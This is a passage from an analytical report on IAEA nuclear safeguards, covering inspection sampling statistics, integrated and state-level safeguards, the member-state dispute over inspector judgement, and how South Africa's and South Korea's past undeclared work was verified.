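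Even in a cooperative country, it can be hard to judge how much checking is enough. After the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, the fuel in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi power station was too radioactive for inspectors to approach. The blackout also stopped the surveillance cameras watching fuel elsewhere on the site. By the end of 2014 the agency had re-verified all the fuel outside those three units, but at the end of 2018 it still could not reach the fuel inside them. Yet it drew the broader conclusion for Japan every year. Instead of counting the fuel it could not reach, it relied on its own cameras, a radiation monitor and visits at short notice, 28 of them between February 2014 and March 2019. The inference that the fuel was still there is a good one, since the radiation that kept inspectors out would also have kept out anyone trying to remove it. But the finding covered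 "all" nuclear material, including some that nobody had been able to verify directly for years.

### An acquisition path worked through

For a state that has power reactors, keeps their spent fuel in safeguarded ponds, and has no declared reprocessing plant, one plausible path is to take spent fuel from a pond and separate the plutonium in a hidden plant. The table follows that path and draws mainly on the signs and concealment methods that Renda and colleagues describe.

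| Step | Traces it could leave | Why the IAEA might miss them |
|---|---|---|
| Build a hidden reprocessing plant | Research papers and trained staff; purchases of special equipment; construction or security fencing in satellite images | The state controls what its scientists publish, buys through several intermediaries, or puts the plant inside an existing secure site |
| Remove spent fuel from the declared pond | A missing or false fuel assembly; a broken seal; camera images; records that do not match the fuel | Inspectors come too rarely, or check too small a sample |
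| Run the hidden plant | Releases to air or water; particles on surfaces and in soil; radioactive waste | The state suppresses the releases, or nobody takes samples nearby |

The IAEA can monitor some of the three steps better than others. Spent fuel in a pond is inventoried and its location is known, so inspectors can check it directly. Building the plant leaves only indirect signs, most of which have innocent explanations. A company that buys heavily shielded equipment may be making medical isotopes, and a chemist who publishes on separating metals may work for a mining firm.

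The IAEA helps analysts weigh such signs with a collection of reference documents called the Physical Model, which grades indicators by how closely they are tied to an activity. A strong indicator is both necessary and sufficient for the activity, so finding it shows that the activity is taking place. A medium one is necessary but not sufficient, and a weak one is neither. Medium indicators are therefore more useful for ruling out an activity than for proving it. If a process requires a certain material and the state has none, the process is not running there, but it is hard to establish that the state has none.

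An evaluation group would look for combinations of evidence. Suppose a state imports shielded equipment, its fuel chemistry specialists stop publishing, and a new building appears on a military site. Each is weak evidence alone, but together they would justify questioning the government, and perhaps requesting access to take environmental samples. If the state then showed the equipment in use at a hospital supplier, the group could close the question about the import but would still have to resolve the other two.

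Renda and colleagues warn, however, that a "quick and dirty" reprocessing plant may be very difficult to observe, particularly before it starts operating. The IAEA's most dependable chance of detecting this path is therefore at the pond, where it reduces its checks once a state has the broader conclusion.

### Integrated safeguards

Nobody can make a weapon from spent fuel without first separating the plutonium. If the IAEA is confident that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant to do this, a government that diverted spent fuel would still have to build one. That would give the agency more time to notice, so it can check the spent fuel ponds less often. The same reasoning applies to the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, which is of little use for weapons unless the state has a secret enrichment plant.

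Cooley and Moran describe how, for a state with the conclusion, the IAEA might give lower priority to detecting the diversion of spent fuel from a power reactor and its store. It would accept a lower chance of detection, or a longer delay before noticing a loss, than in a state without the conclusion.

The IAEA introduced the new arrangements in Japan in stages, starting in 2004 with research reactors, spent fuel stores and power reactors that did not use mixed plutonium-uranium fuel. It added other power reactors and uranium fuel plants in 2005 and the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in 2008, and covered the last facilities in January 2011. The Nuclear Regulation Authority says the change saved inspection effort, especially at light water reactors (the ordinary type of power reactor) and plants that make low-enriched fuel, but does not say how much. Savings would be expected there, because a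 state would need at least one hidden plant to turn that material into a weapon. Separated plutonium needs no further reprocessing, and the IAEA keeps an on-site laboratory and unattended measuring systems at Rokkasho.

The remaining inspections also became harder to predict. In trials before the change, inspectors had tested replacing scheduled visits to Japanese reactors and fuel stores with random ones. An operator who knows the date of the next inspection can remove fuel the day after the last one and use the whole interval to hide the loss. If inspectors may come in any week, he runs some risk of being caught throughout the year, even if they visit only a few times. At some plants the operator also enters data in an electronic "mailbox" and cannot change the data afterwards, so inspectors who arrive at short notice can compare the material with what he has already reported.

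A state therefore trades frequent, scheduled inspections for fewer visits that it must always be ready to receive. The IAEA's Director General at the time, ElBaradei (2004), in *'[V]erification and diplomacy, used in conjunction, can be effective'*, said that starting an AP and integrated safeguards always brought a temporary increase in work and cost. Until Japan joined, the agency had applied integrated safeguards only in countries with small fuel cycles, and its savings had been modest.

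### If the conclusion is wrong

One objection to integrated safeguards is that they make a mistake harder to correct. If the IAEA wrongly concludes that a state has no hidden reprocessing plant, it will watch the state's spent fuel less closely, even though that is the material the plant needs.

A rough calculation shows how much this could cost. Let *a* be the chance that inspectors notice the removal of spent fuel, and *b* the chance that evaluators find the hidden plant in the same period. If the two are independent, the chance of detecting the scheme by at least one of these routes is

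1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

Suppose, for illustration, that *a* is 90 per cent and *b* is 30 per cent. The chance of detection is then 93 per cent. If the agency relaxes its checks until *a* is 50 per cent, that chance falls to 65 per cent. But a state that has a hidden plant despite holding the broader conclusion is probably better than average at hiding things. If *b* is only 10 per cent for such a state, the same relaxation lowers the chance of detection from 91 per cent to 55 per cent.

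These losses arise only where the conclusion is false. Where it is true, checking spent fuel less often adds little risk, because the state has nowhere to reprocess it secretly, and the agency can send the freed inspectors to countries it knows less about. Integrated safeguards therefore make sense only if false conclusions are rare. Nobody has measured how often they occur, because the IAEA would learn of a false conclusion only by discovering the undeclared work it had missed.

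The IAEA keeps looking after it has drawn the conclusion. Its glossary, which Renda and colleagues quote, defines a plan for a state with an AP as one that lets the agency "draw and maintain" its conclusion about undeclared activities, and the plan has to cover every technically plausible path. The IAEA said in its 2004 report that it used complementary access both to reach such conclusions and to reaffirm them. In Japan, inspectors made 24 complementary access visits in each of 2018 and 2019, about the yearly average since 2000, although Japan had held the conclusion for some fifteen years.

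A state can also lose the conclusion, so renewal is evidently more than a formality. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records one state, unnamed in the summary, for which the Secretariat had drawn the conclusion before but could not do so for 2019.

Annual renewal is a weaker protection than it sounds because the yearly evaluations are not independent. Much the same group applies much the same methods to a file that grows a little each year, so a plant missed in the first evaluation is likely to be missed in the second. Fifteen years without a finding are therefore much weaker evidence than fifteen independent searches would be. A false conclusion is most likely to be discovered when something new reaches the file, such as another state's report of an export, a fresh satellite image or an unexpected particle in a sample.

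## The dispute over judgement: what can and cannot be given a number

The IAEA can say how likely a check of a plutonium store is to reveal a loss, but it has no comparable figure for its chance of finding a secret reprocessing plant, so it must rely on its staff's judgement. Between 2012 and 2014, member states argued over how much of that judgement to accept. The dispute was about the state-level concept, under which the IAEA plans and evaluates safeguards for a state as a whole rather than facility by facility. Critics feared it would replace rules that treated all states alike with the opinions of officials in Vienna.

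### Four numbers for declared material

The older rules, called the Safeguards Criteria, date from the late 1980s. They told inspectors how often to visit each type of facility and how much to check there. Hibbs and colleagues name four numerical parameters behind this kind of inspection:

- **Significant quantity** sets the size of loss that matters, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium.
- **Detection time** is the longest the agency is willing to let pass between a diversion and its discovery. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for spent fuel, and one year for natural, depleted or low-enriched uranium.
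- **Detection probability**, here the chance of catching a loss of that size, is 20, 50 or 90 per cent under the Criteria, according to the IAEA, depending on the material and the purpose of the inspection.
- **False-alarm probability** is the chance that a check reports a loss when nothing is missing.

The detection times reflect how long a state would need to turn each material into a weapon. The Criteria are based on the assumption that any state might have the skills to do this, so inspectors do not have to judge whether a particular state does.

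Inspectors use a detection probability to work out how many items to measure. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each declared to hold 2 kilograms of plutonium. The operator would have to empty four of them to obtain a significant quantity. Inspectors do not want to measure all 100, so they need to know how large a random sample to draw.

Let *N* be the number of containers, *D* the number the operator has falsified, *n* the size of the sample, and *b* the accepted chance of missing every falsified container. The chance that one particular falsified container escapes the sample is 1 − *n*/*N*. If it does escape, the chance that another escapes too is 1 − *n*/(*N* − 1), and so on until there are *D* such terms. Multiplied together, they give the exact chance of missing them all. Because the terms are nearly equal, we can replace each with the middle one, 1 − *n*/(*N* − (*D* − 1)/2), set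 the product equal to *b*, and solve for *n*:

*n* = (1 − *b*^(1/*D*)) × (*N* − (*D* − 1)/2).

For the plutonium store, *N* is 100 and *D* is 4. The last column below comes from multiplying out the exact terms, as a check on the approximation.

| Detection probability wanted | Formula gives | Containers to measure | Exact detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.3 | 6 | 22% |
| 50% | 15.7 | 16 | 51% |
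| 90% | 43.1 | 44 | 91% |

These figures hold no matter how cunning the operator is. He can choose which four containers to empty, but he cannot know which ones the inspectors will draw, so no choice is better than another. The inspectors don't need to judge whether he is honest, and they can give the same guarantee in every country.

The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a falsified container when they measure it. That is easy if the container is empty, but the operator could instead take 100 grams from each of 80 containers. A sample of two would then have a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of those containers, but the inspectors would have to notice that 5 per cent of its plutonium was missing. Every measurement has some error, and a test sensitive enough to detect such a small loss will sometimes flag a full container. If it wrongly flags one full container in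 a hundred, a sample of 44 full containers will produce at least one false alarm about 36 per cent of the time. The agency therefore has to balance the chance of missing a real loss against the chance of a false alarm, and it can do so because it can measure how accurate its instruments are.

### No list to sample from

The formula works only if *N* is known and the falsified items are among the *N*. A secret plant is not among the declared places, so a random sample of those places will never include it, no matter how large.

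Inspectors might try to make a list by dividing the country into squares. In a country of 100,000 square kilometres with one hidden plant, each square kilometre would be an item. With *D* equal to 1, the formula reduces to *n* = (1 − *b*) × *N*. Inspectors would have to search 50,000 squares for a 50 per cent chance of visiting the right one, and 90,000 for a 90 per cent chance. They would also have to recognise the plant, which might be under a warehouse.

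The IAEA instead looks where its information points, which is much more efficient. But the agency's chance of success depends on how well the state hides its work and which clues the state overlooks, and the agency can't measure either in advance. The state may also choose its hiding place after studying where inspectors usually look.

In 2014 the IAEA said it would continue to plan its work at declared facilities by detection probabilities, but would specify the level of effort for undeclared material and activities "in more general terms". It gave an example of an acquisition path that involves both declared and secret sites. A state diverts uranium from a declared conversion plant, makes it into targets in a secret workshop, irradiates them in a declared research reactor, and separates the resulting plutonium at a secret site. Inspectors have established methods for the conversion plant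 and the reactor. For the workshop and the separation site, they depend on environmental samples, published research and, where the state has an Additional Protocol, complementary access.

Even so, the chance of detection at a declared step sets a minimum for the whole path. If inspectors would catch the diversion at the conversion plant half the time, their chance of catching the scheme somewhere is at least half, however poor they are at finding secret workshops. A path with no declared step has no such minimum, and Iraq's enrichment programme took roughly that kind of path.

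### What the IAEA uses instead

For undeclared work, the IAEA checks whether its plan covers the state's acquisition paths, whether its sources agree, and whether it has resolved the questions that arose. It uses these checks instead of a detection probability.

To assess coverage, the IAEA reviews each evaluation group's annual plan after staff have done the work. It asks whether the planned activities suited the objectives for detecting each step, whether staff carried them all out, and whether they did so well enough to meet those objectives. If not, it can schedule more activities. These are sensible checks on effort, but a group could pass them all and still miss a plant, because it may have planned to look for the wrong signs.

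Checks for consistency are closer to detection, since they can expose something the state did not intend to reveal. The agency receives about 700,000 entries in nuclear material accounts each year. It compares one state's exports with another's imports, and it compares what partner countries declare about their research. It can also check a state's stock of depleted uranium against an IAEA directory of radiotherapy centres, because some radiotherapy machines use the metal as shielding. If a hospital machine is missing from the accounts, the reason is far more likely to be an oversight than a weapons programme, but the omission shows that the accounts are incomplete, and inspectors can then ask what else is missing.

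The requirement to resolve questions stops the agency from forgetting about a discrepancy it has noticed. But officials still decide when an explanation is good enough, and they could be too easily satisfied by a friendly government or too hard on an awkward one.

Internal review is meant to catch mistaken judgements. The evaluation group's division reviews its report, and the division's director has to clear it. A departmental committee and its subcommittee then examine the report, and a separate section that evaluates effectiveness checks its quality. The committee recommends a conclusion to the Director General. These reviews should catch a weak inference or one analyst's eccentric judgement. They are less likely to catch an assumption that the whole department shares, because every reviewer before the Director General works there. Auditors from outside the department periodically examine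 its processes, but it is easier to check that staff followed a procedure than to check that they reached the right conclusion about a country.

### What the Secretariat proposed

The Secretariat first used the term "state-level concept" in its safeguards report for 2004. *The Future of IAEA Safeguards* (2020) traces the idea in part to a plan from 2000 that the Secretariat first called "risk-informed" and later "information-driven" safeguards. The volume came out of talks between Russian and American experts, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, organised with the Center for Energy and Security Studies in Moscow. The Secretariat argued that the number of facilities was growing faster than its resources, so if it spread inspections evenly it would do all of them less well. Its workload kept growing, and in the five years to 2014 the agency took on 14 per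 cent more nuclear material and 136 more facilities and other locations.

It also objected to the Criteria themselves, which listed activities for inspectors to carry out but not what each was supposed to achieve. Inspectors therefore tended to concentrate on completing the list, and Iraq had shown that doing so could reveal little about a state's nuclear activities.

The agency had already written customised plans for states under integrated safeguards, but these still started from the Criteria. The IAEA's *The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards Implementation at the State Level* (2013) set out a more ambitious version. Every state would receive its own plan, called a state-level approach, based on an analysis of its acquisition paths. The change would be greatest for states that already had the broader conclusion. In those states, the agency would pursue only selected objectives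 each year, instead of every objective on every plausible path, and would stop using the Criteria to decide how much to inspect. In other states with a CSA, the Criteria would remain the main basis for inspecting declared facilities.

Plans could differ from country to country because of six "state-specific factors". The IAEA calls the list exhaustive and the factors objective. The last column below shows where an official might still have to make a judgement.

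| Factor | What the IAEA considers | Where judgement could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements and current conclusion | Which agreements are in force; whether the state has the broader conclusion | The conclusion is itself partly a judgement |
| Fuel cycle and technical capabilities | Facilities, material, research and trade; ability to build enrichment or reprocessing plants | How soon the state could acquire a skill it lacks |
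| Capabilities of the national or regional authority | Its inspections, equipment and accounting data | How far to rely on its work |
| Measures the agency can use there | Remote monitoring, unannounced inspections, electronic mailboxes | Very little, since a measure is either workable or not |
| Cooperation | Punctual, complete reports; access; visas for inspectors; answers to questions | What counts as a responsive answer |
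| The agency's past experience | Power cuts, delayed samples, local security, unresolved anomalies | How much weight to give an old problem |

Some of these factors are easy to check from records, such as how many days late a declaration arrived. An estimate of how long a country would need to build its first centrifuge plant is harder to check, and it can have large effects. Given the five-year limit on plausible paths, a group that estimates four years will plan for the centrifuge path, while a group that estimates six can leave it out.

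### What the critics feared

According to NTI, questions from Russia and other states started the debate in Vienna. Hibbs and colleagues say that in 2012 several states complained that they had no clear description of the concept and wanted the Board to discuss it. Some warned that it could lead the Secretariat towards biased and politically motivated conclusions. The main worries were about the state-specific factors and information from outside the agency's own inspections. Russia was still pressing the general point in 2019, when its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told a Moscow conference that safeguards must remain "unbiased and depoliticised".

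In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference asked for a report, which the Director General delivered the following August. The Board took note of it but had more questions. The Secretariat then invited written comments, received 18 responses, and held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. In August 2014 it published the 60-plus-page supplementary document, which tried to answer those questions.

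The critics' basic worry was that discretion would give officials powers that states had never granted. The IAEA replied that the concept created no new rights or obligations, and could not be used to gain AP access in a state without an AP. A customised plan could change how often inspectors came and how much they checked, but only within what the agreement already allowed. The agency also said that acquisition path analysis does not involve judging whether a state intends to build a weapon, and that it would consult each state while developing that state's plan.

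These limits make it harder for an official to act on a hunch about a government's motives, but they do much less to prevent a mistaken or slanted estimate of its technical abilities. Two analysts who disagree about a country's politics could let that disagreement affect their estimates of how fast its engineers work, perhaps without realising it.

One objection was that states would be treated unequally. States with the same type of facility and material could expect much the same inspections under the Criteria, but might not under customised plans. The IAEA replied that it would apply the same objectives and procedures to all states with the same type of agreement, and that it aimed to optimise work within each state, not to move inspections from one group of states to another. An advisory group to the Director General, with 18 members from a range of countries, had also examined the factors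 and stressed objectivity and non-discrimination.

The agency's spending was uneven. In 2014 the 53 states under integrated safeguards held 75 per cent of all safeguarded material and accounted for about half of the safeguards budget. The 55 states with only a CSA held 2 per cent of the material and accounted for more than 20 per cent of the budget. This is weak evidence that customised plans discriminate, because the agency had not yet introduced them in the second group. Small facilities also have fixed costs, and Iran, which had no AP in force, presumably accounted for much of that group's share of the budget.

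The critics were right that equal inspections are easier to verify than equal procedures, because a diplomat can compare two lists of visits but not two confidential analyses. But identical inspections do not give the same assurance in every country. Two countries might have the same reactor, but one could build a reprocessing plant in a year while the other would need ten. A monthly check of spent fuel is more valuable in the first. Treating them differently is reasonable if the agency has assessed their capabilities correctly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has.

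The IAEA may receive information about a state from another government, an organisation or an individual. Some of it concerns attempts to buy nuclear equipment, and some comes from intelligence services. A government could use such reports to direct inspectors towards a rival, and the accused state may be unable to examine the source.

The IAEA answered that third-party information is a very small part of what it receives, that it has found some reports credible and others not, and that it always begins by approaching the state concerned. The small share is not very reassuring, because a single report can matter more than thousands of routine entries. The satellite images of Nyongbyon showed inspectors where to ask for access, which North Korea's accounts never would have done. The agency's practice of testing each report is a better answer. According to NTI, outside information can help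 the agency decide where to look, but its conclusion has to rest on findings from its own safeguards activities.

That protects a state from being condemned on another government's word, but not from unequal scrutiny. Governments have more reason to report on their adversaries than on their friends. An agency that investigated every tip fairly would still investigate some countries more often, and a hidden programme in a country with powerful friends might attract no tips. The IAEA can partly compensate by collecting its own information. By 2014 it had contracts with about 20 commercial suppliers of satellite images and subscribed to news and scientific databases. It can search these for information about any country, whether or not another government has complained.

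A General Conference resolution ended the formal debate in 2015. It called on the agency to carry out state-level safeguards in strict accordance with existing agreements and to develop the plans in consultation with the states concerned. The Secretariat could go ahead, and by the end of 2019 it had plans for 132 of the 183 states where it applied safeguards.

### What remains in dispute

The Russian and American experts who met in 2019 and 2020 agreed on more than their organisers had expected. When they disagreed, Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA often took the same side against former officials of national governments. The dispute therefore seems to be at least partly about how an inspectorate should work, and not only about the rivalry between the two countries.

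Much of their criticism concerned secrecy. Bytchkov and Cooley noted in 2020 that the plans are internal documents that even the state concerned cannot see, and that nobody had independently assessed their effectiveness. They also said that narrowly customised objectives might make the results less objective, and that the Secretariat should compare its plans for consistency. The Secretariat says that it discusses the relevant parts of a plan with the state. It has good reason to withhold the rest, because a government that knew which paths had low priority could use those.

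But the Secretariat could explain its methods without revealing its plans for any country. Hibbs and colleagues say that the official reports do not explain in detail how evaluation groups avoid errors and bias, and that member states may find it hard to tell who is responsible for each judgement. They do not think the internal procedures are particularly sensitive, and they recommend that the agency publish an account of how it reaches conclusions, corroborates outside information and controls quality. Some participants in the talks wanted to go further, with a "safeguards auditor" or the return of a classified technical report that once accompanied the annual one. An auditor with access to the files could check whether the agency had judged similar countries in similar ways, which readers of a published account could not do.

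Hibbs and colleagues also want to know how the agency measures its performance in verifying that a state has no undeclared material or activities. They point out that the IAEA's 2002 framework described all safeguards conclusions as subject to uncertainty, and suggest that the agency repeat this in its annual reports. This would be a modest improvement because readers would be less likely to treat the conclusion as proof, but they still would not know how large the uncertainty was.

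In July 2019 the IAEA announced a project to improve its state-level plans, partly by standardising how it assesses a state's key capabilities and defining better performance targets. NTI urged both governments to support it. Standard assessments should reduce the chance that two groups reach different answers from the same facts. Targets for undeclared work are harder to write. The agency could require its staff to reassess every path each year, or to follow up an unexplained import within a set number of weeks, but meeting those targets would not establish the probability of finding a secret plant.

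The agency could learn something about that probability by testing its analysts as it once tested its seal examiners. It could give evaluation groups invented files, some with traces of a secret programme and some without, and count how many programmes they found and how many innocent states they suspected. This would measure the detection and false-alarm rates of the analysis, but not how often a real state with a secret programme leaves such traces.

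## South Africa and South Korea: clearing a state with undeclared work in its past

South Africa and South Korea both did secret nuclear work, later opened it to inspectors, and then received the broader conclusion. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before it had a CSA, so the weapons did not breach one. South Korea had been under a CSA since 1975 but failed to report several small experiments. In each case, the IAEA had to decide when the state's account of its past work was complete enough to accept.

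### Rebuilding South Africa's production history

According to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), South Africa's government decided in 1974 to build a small nuclear deterrent. The Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC) made highly enriched uranium in a pilot plant near Pretoria, and Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, built most of the weapons. The government stopped production in November 1989, with six devices complete and the uranium core of a seventh ready. By 6 September 1991 workers had melted the uranium down and returned it to the AEC. South Africa's comprehensive safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later. In its initial report that October, South Africa listed its uranium but did not mention the weapons.

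The General Conference had asked the IAEA to check that this report was complete, and the agency appointed a team of senior safeguards staff. South Africa first offered the operating records of the pilot plant. According to the IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992), the team considered these records insufficient and also obtained accounting records, import data and figures for electricity use. A CSA requires a state to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s.

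The team also had to establish that the records were genuine. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, former inspectors recall sending sample pages to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which all dated them correctly. One inspector, who reworked fifteen years of operations with a hand calculator, said the record-keepers had personal quirks he did not think anyone could fake.

The team then tested the declared amount of highly enriched uranium in two ways. The first used the fact that an enrichment plant concentrates uranium-235 but does not create or destroy it:

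uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched products + uranium-235 in the tails.

The tails are the depleted uranium left over. If South Africa had kept back some enriched uranium, the declared amounts on the right would add up to less than the feed. In 1992 the team found an apparent discrepancy, but the AEC had never measured its tails carefully because it considered them nearly worthless. The sum was therefore bound to be imprecise.

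*Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran, 1994) gives the figures needed to calculate the uncertainty in how much uranium-235 the plant left in its tails. The tails weighed about 371,000 kilograms and had an average uranium-235 content of 0.456 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.071 percentage points in that average. One standard deviation is therefore about 263 kilograms of uranium-235 (371,000 × 0.00071). The uncertainty the AEC itself published is two standard deviations, or about 526 kilograms, which is about 21 significant quantities.

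The AEC said this uncertainty was more than five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran infers that the discrepancy was less than about 105 kilograms, and that the enriched uranium on hand was less than the balance implied. Albright (2015), in *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa*, estimates that seven weapon cores held 385 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, or 55 kilograms each. At that rate, 105 kilograms would be enough for about two weapons.

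A gap that small relative to the uncertainty would be unsurprising whether nothing was missing or two weapons' worth was. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 105-kilogram gap is only about 8 per cent more likely when South Africa has hidden 105 kilograms than when it has hidden none, so the balance is almost no help in deciding which is true.

For the second test, the team worked out, without using the tails, how much highly enriched uranium the pilot plant could have produced given its shutdowns, operating conditions and the chemical losses specific to its process. This was probably the better test, since a plant cannot have enriched uranium while idle. But it depended on the operating records, which is why their authenticity mattered so much.

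By September 1993 the team had substantially reduced the discrepancy by reviewing the records of particular operating periods and shutdowns. The IAEA did not publish the amount that remained. It wrote that "it is reasonable to conclude" that the highly enriched uranium the plant could have produced was "consistent with the amounts declared in the initial report". It also used the phrase "it is reasonable to conclude" for the uranium-235 balance. "Consistent" is a fair word because the evidence fitted the declaration but could not rule out a modest hidden stock.

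The agency was more cautious about natural and depleted uranium. Neither the AEC nor Armscor had recorded how much went into the weapons programme, because they regarded it as ordinary metal. The IAEA could say only that it had no indication that "substantial amounts" were unaccounted for. It also did not resolve a discrepancy at South Africa's larger enrichment plant, which it had given lower priority because the plant was designed to make only low-enriched uranium.

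### What inspectors saw before and after the disclosure

In September 1992, six months before South Africa admitted to the weapons programme, the IAEA said in the team's first report that it had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete. This seems to have been correct, because the uranium from the weapons was in the inventory. But the team had visited two places connected with the weapons without learning their purpose.

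One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert that the agency had asked to see after receiving information about it. Inspectors saw a corrugated metal building, which the air force said was a store and workshop, and took environmental samples. They reported no evidence of nuclear testing there. South Africa had sunk two shafts at Vastrap for an underground test, but it abandoned the site in 1977, two years before it completed its first device, so there was no explosion for the samples to detect. The other place was Building 5000 at the Pelindaba nuclear centre, which the AEC described as an abandoned facility for reactor experiments. Cochran thinks early weapons manufacture probably took place there.

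South Africa's stock of enriched uranium was a better clue. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, later said it was larger than the country's research reactor could explain. He was relieved when the government disclosed its past work, because otherwise the agency would have had to raise the matter itself.

President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme to parliament on 24 March 1993. He had ordered the weapons documents destroyed a week earlier, and officials finished the day before he spoke. There was good reason to destroy weapon designs, since another government or a thief could use them, but it also meant that South Africa had decided which papers inspectors would see.

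After the disclosure, the team interviewed the programme's main staff and audited the transfers of highly enriched uranium between the AEC and Armscor. The IAEA concluded that all the uranium had been returned, though it evidently allowed for small losses, since Albright estimates that the weapons programme received 478 kilograms and lost about 6. The team also compared the log books kept during each weapon's construction with handwritten lists of dismantled parts, and matched the identification numbers on surviving components. South Africa had no such lists for its first device, built for a demonstration test.

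South Africa let inspectors into every facility they asked to visit, including some the inspectors had identified themselves. Perricos recalled a letter promising access anywhere at any time. In July 1993 inspectors watched workers fill the Kalahari shafts with sand and reinforced concrete.

The team recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy it. In PNNL's account, Perricos describes filling large trucks with the programme's papers and burning them in the desert. The inspectors' own notes went into a safe at the IAEA, and he did not know what happened to them after that. Later evaluators would therefore find it very hard to repeat the comparison and would have to rely heavily on the team's judgement.

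Some of the accounting took years longer. Albright says that the agency and South Africa later measured small quantities of highly enriched uranium in thousands of waste drums, which slightly increased the declared stock. The drums stood on a hill, and the former inspectors recall that the ones at the back were hard to reach for a proper random sample. The Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* records that South Africa adopted an AP in 2002 and first received the broader conclusion for 2010, seventeen years after the 1993 report.

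### South Korea's experiments

South Korea's AP entered into force in February 2004. On 23 August, the government submitted its first declaration under the protocol and told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000. It said it had learned of this only in June. The table, based on the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004), shows how that work and three other activities came to light.

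| Activity | Date | Result | How the IAEA learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment | 1979–81 | A very small amount of uranium at 0.72% uranium-235, barely above the natural level | It asked about open-source information |
| Plutonium separation | 1982 | About 0.7 g of plutonium in the irradiated fuel, of which South Korea thought it had less than 40 mg in solution | It found particles in environmental samples |
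| Conversion to uranium metal | 1980s | About 154 kg of natural uranium metal | Partly from its own verification visits |
| Laser enrichment | 2000 | 200 mg of uranium enriched to 10% on average and up to 77% | South Korea declared it |

The amounts of plutonium and enriched uranium were tiny. It would take more than 11,000 batches of 0.7 grams to make a significant quantity of plutonium. Even if all 200 milligrams of the laser-enriched uranium had been highly enriched, it would take 125,000 such batches to reach 25 kilograms. There was more natural uranium metal, but nobody could use it as a weapon's explosive material without enriching it or using it to produce plutonium.

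South Korea's disclosure was only partly voluntary. In November 1997 the IAEA found two particles of irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from a research reactor in Seoul. The samples came from hot cells, the shielded chambers where staff handle highly radioactive material. Sampling in hot cells was fairly new, so the agency treated the result with caution. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not admit to separating plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the agency asked for an explanation that December. South Korea acknowledged the plutonium separation experiment in March 2004.

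South Korea had been even less forthcoming about the lasers. It refused IAEA requests to visit KAERI's laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003. Inspectors visited the centre after the AP took effect, but South Korea would not yet let them take environmental samples. It still said the laser programme used no nuclear material, which the August declaration contradicted. South Korea was entitled to refuse the earlier visits because the IAEA had requested them only as a transparency measure, but the refusals turned out to be a fairly good sign that something was wrong.

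Between late August and early November 2004, inspectors visited the sites, interviewed scientists, took samples and sealed the main pieces of dismantled equipment. They then checked South Korea's account. A computer model of the laser equipment gave enrichment levels that matched the declared ones, and preliminary samples of the product averaged about 10 per cent enrichment. Analysis of the plutonium samples showed that the plutonium could not have been separated after 1982. South Korea also had records of how long the fuel had been in the reactor, so the agency could estimate how much plutonium the fuel had contained, which it had been unable to do in North Korea.

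IAEA inspectors could not check everything. South Korea had dismantled its uranium metal laboratories in 1994, so the agency could not confirm how much metal they had made. Samples of uranium said to come from a former coal mine turned out to be depleted, though uranium from a mine should be natural. South Korean officials said that no operating records of the plutonium experiment remained. Some earlier records were false. An inventory dated 31 May 1982 listed the fuel as still in the reactor, when scientists had already removed it to extract the plutonium.

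The government said that scientists had done all this without its knowledge or permission. KAERI's president had authorised the laser work, which involved about fourteen scientists. If the government did not know, the experiments are weaker evidence of an official weapons programme. But in that case it also could not guarantee that its declarations were complete, and the agency had more reason to look for other work the government might not know about.

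On 26 November 2004 the Board concluded that the failure to report was "of serious concern", but that the quantities were not significant and there was no indication that the experiments had continued (IAEA, 2004). It welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and cooperation, and did not declare the country in non-compliance or refer it to the Security Council, as it had done with North Korea. South Korea later received the broader conclusion, but could hardly have received it for 2004 because the agency was still checking whether its declarations were complete.

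### How much disclosure and cooperation prove

When a government admits to past undeclared work, that is weak evidence that it has nothing more to disclose, because it might be using an old, finished programme to distract inspectors from another. The South Korean and South African disclosures were more useful for the detail they supplied. South Korea's description of its laser equipment allowed the IAEA to calculate what the equipment should have produced, and inspectors used South Africa's explanation of its weapons to match numbered parts to log books.

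The most persuasive evidence was physical or had been created long before anyone expected an inspection. South Korea could not change the age of its plutonium, and South Africa would have found it very hard to forge fifteen years of daily plant records without contradictions. Later cooperation could not replace such evidence where it was missing, as it was for the uranium metal in both countries.

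Cooperation is stronger evidence when it exposes a state to a risk of being caught. South Africa took such a risk when it handed over its production records, because inspectors might have found a period of undeclared output. It risked much less when it opened Armscor's main weapons buildings, which it had decontaminated before the CSA took effect.

With time, the agency could measure the waste drums and repeat the samples from Seoul, and any state or former employee with contrary information had longer to come forward. But South Korea's metal laboratories had been gone for a decade by the time inspectors could ask about them.

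By the time the IAEA reached its findings, both governments wanted it to clear them and helped it do so. A state that leaves questions about its past unresolved, as Iran has, gives the agency much less to work with. These cases therefore do not show that the same methods would work against a government determined to hide something. The closest test was the period before South Korea admitted to the plutonium experiment, and the result was mixed. Environmental sampling detected the experiment despite false records, but only fifteen years later and at a reactor the agency already inspected. The IAEA had not established that KAERI's lasers had enriched uranium until South Korea told it.

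## Iran and Ukraine: a finding withheld and a finding lost

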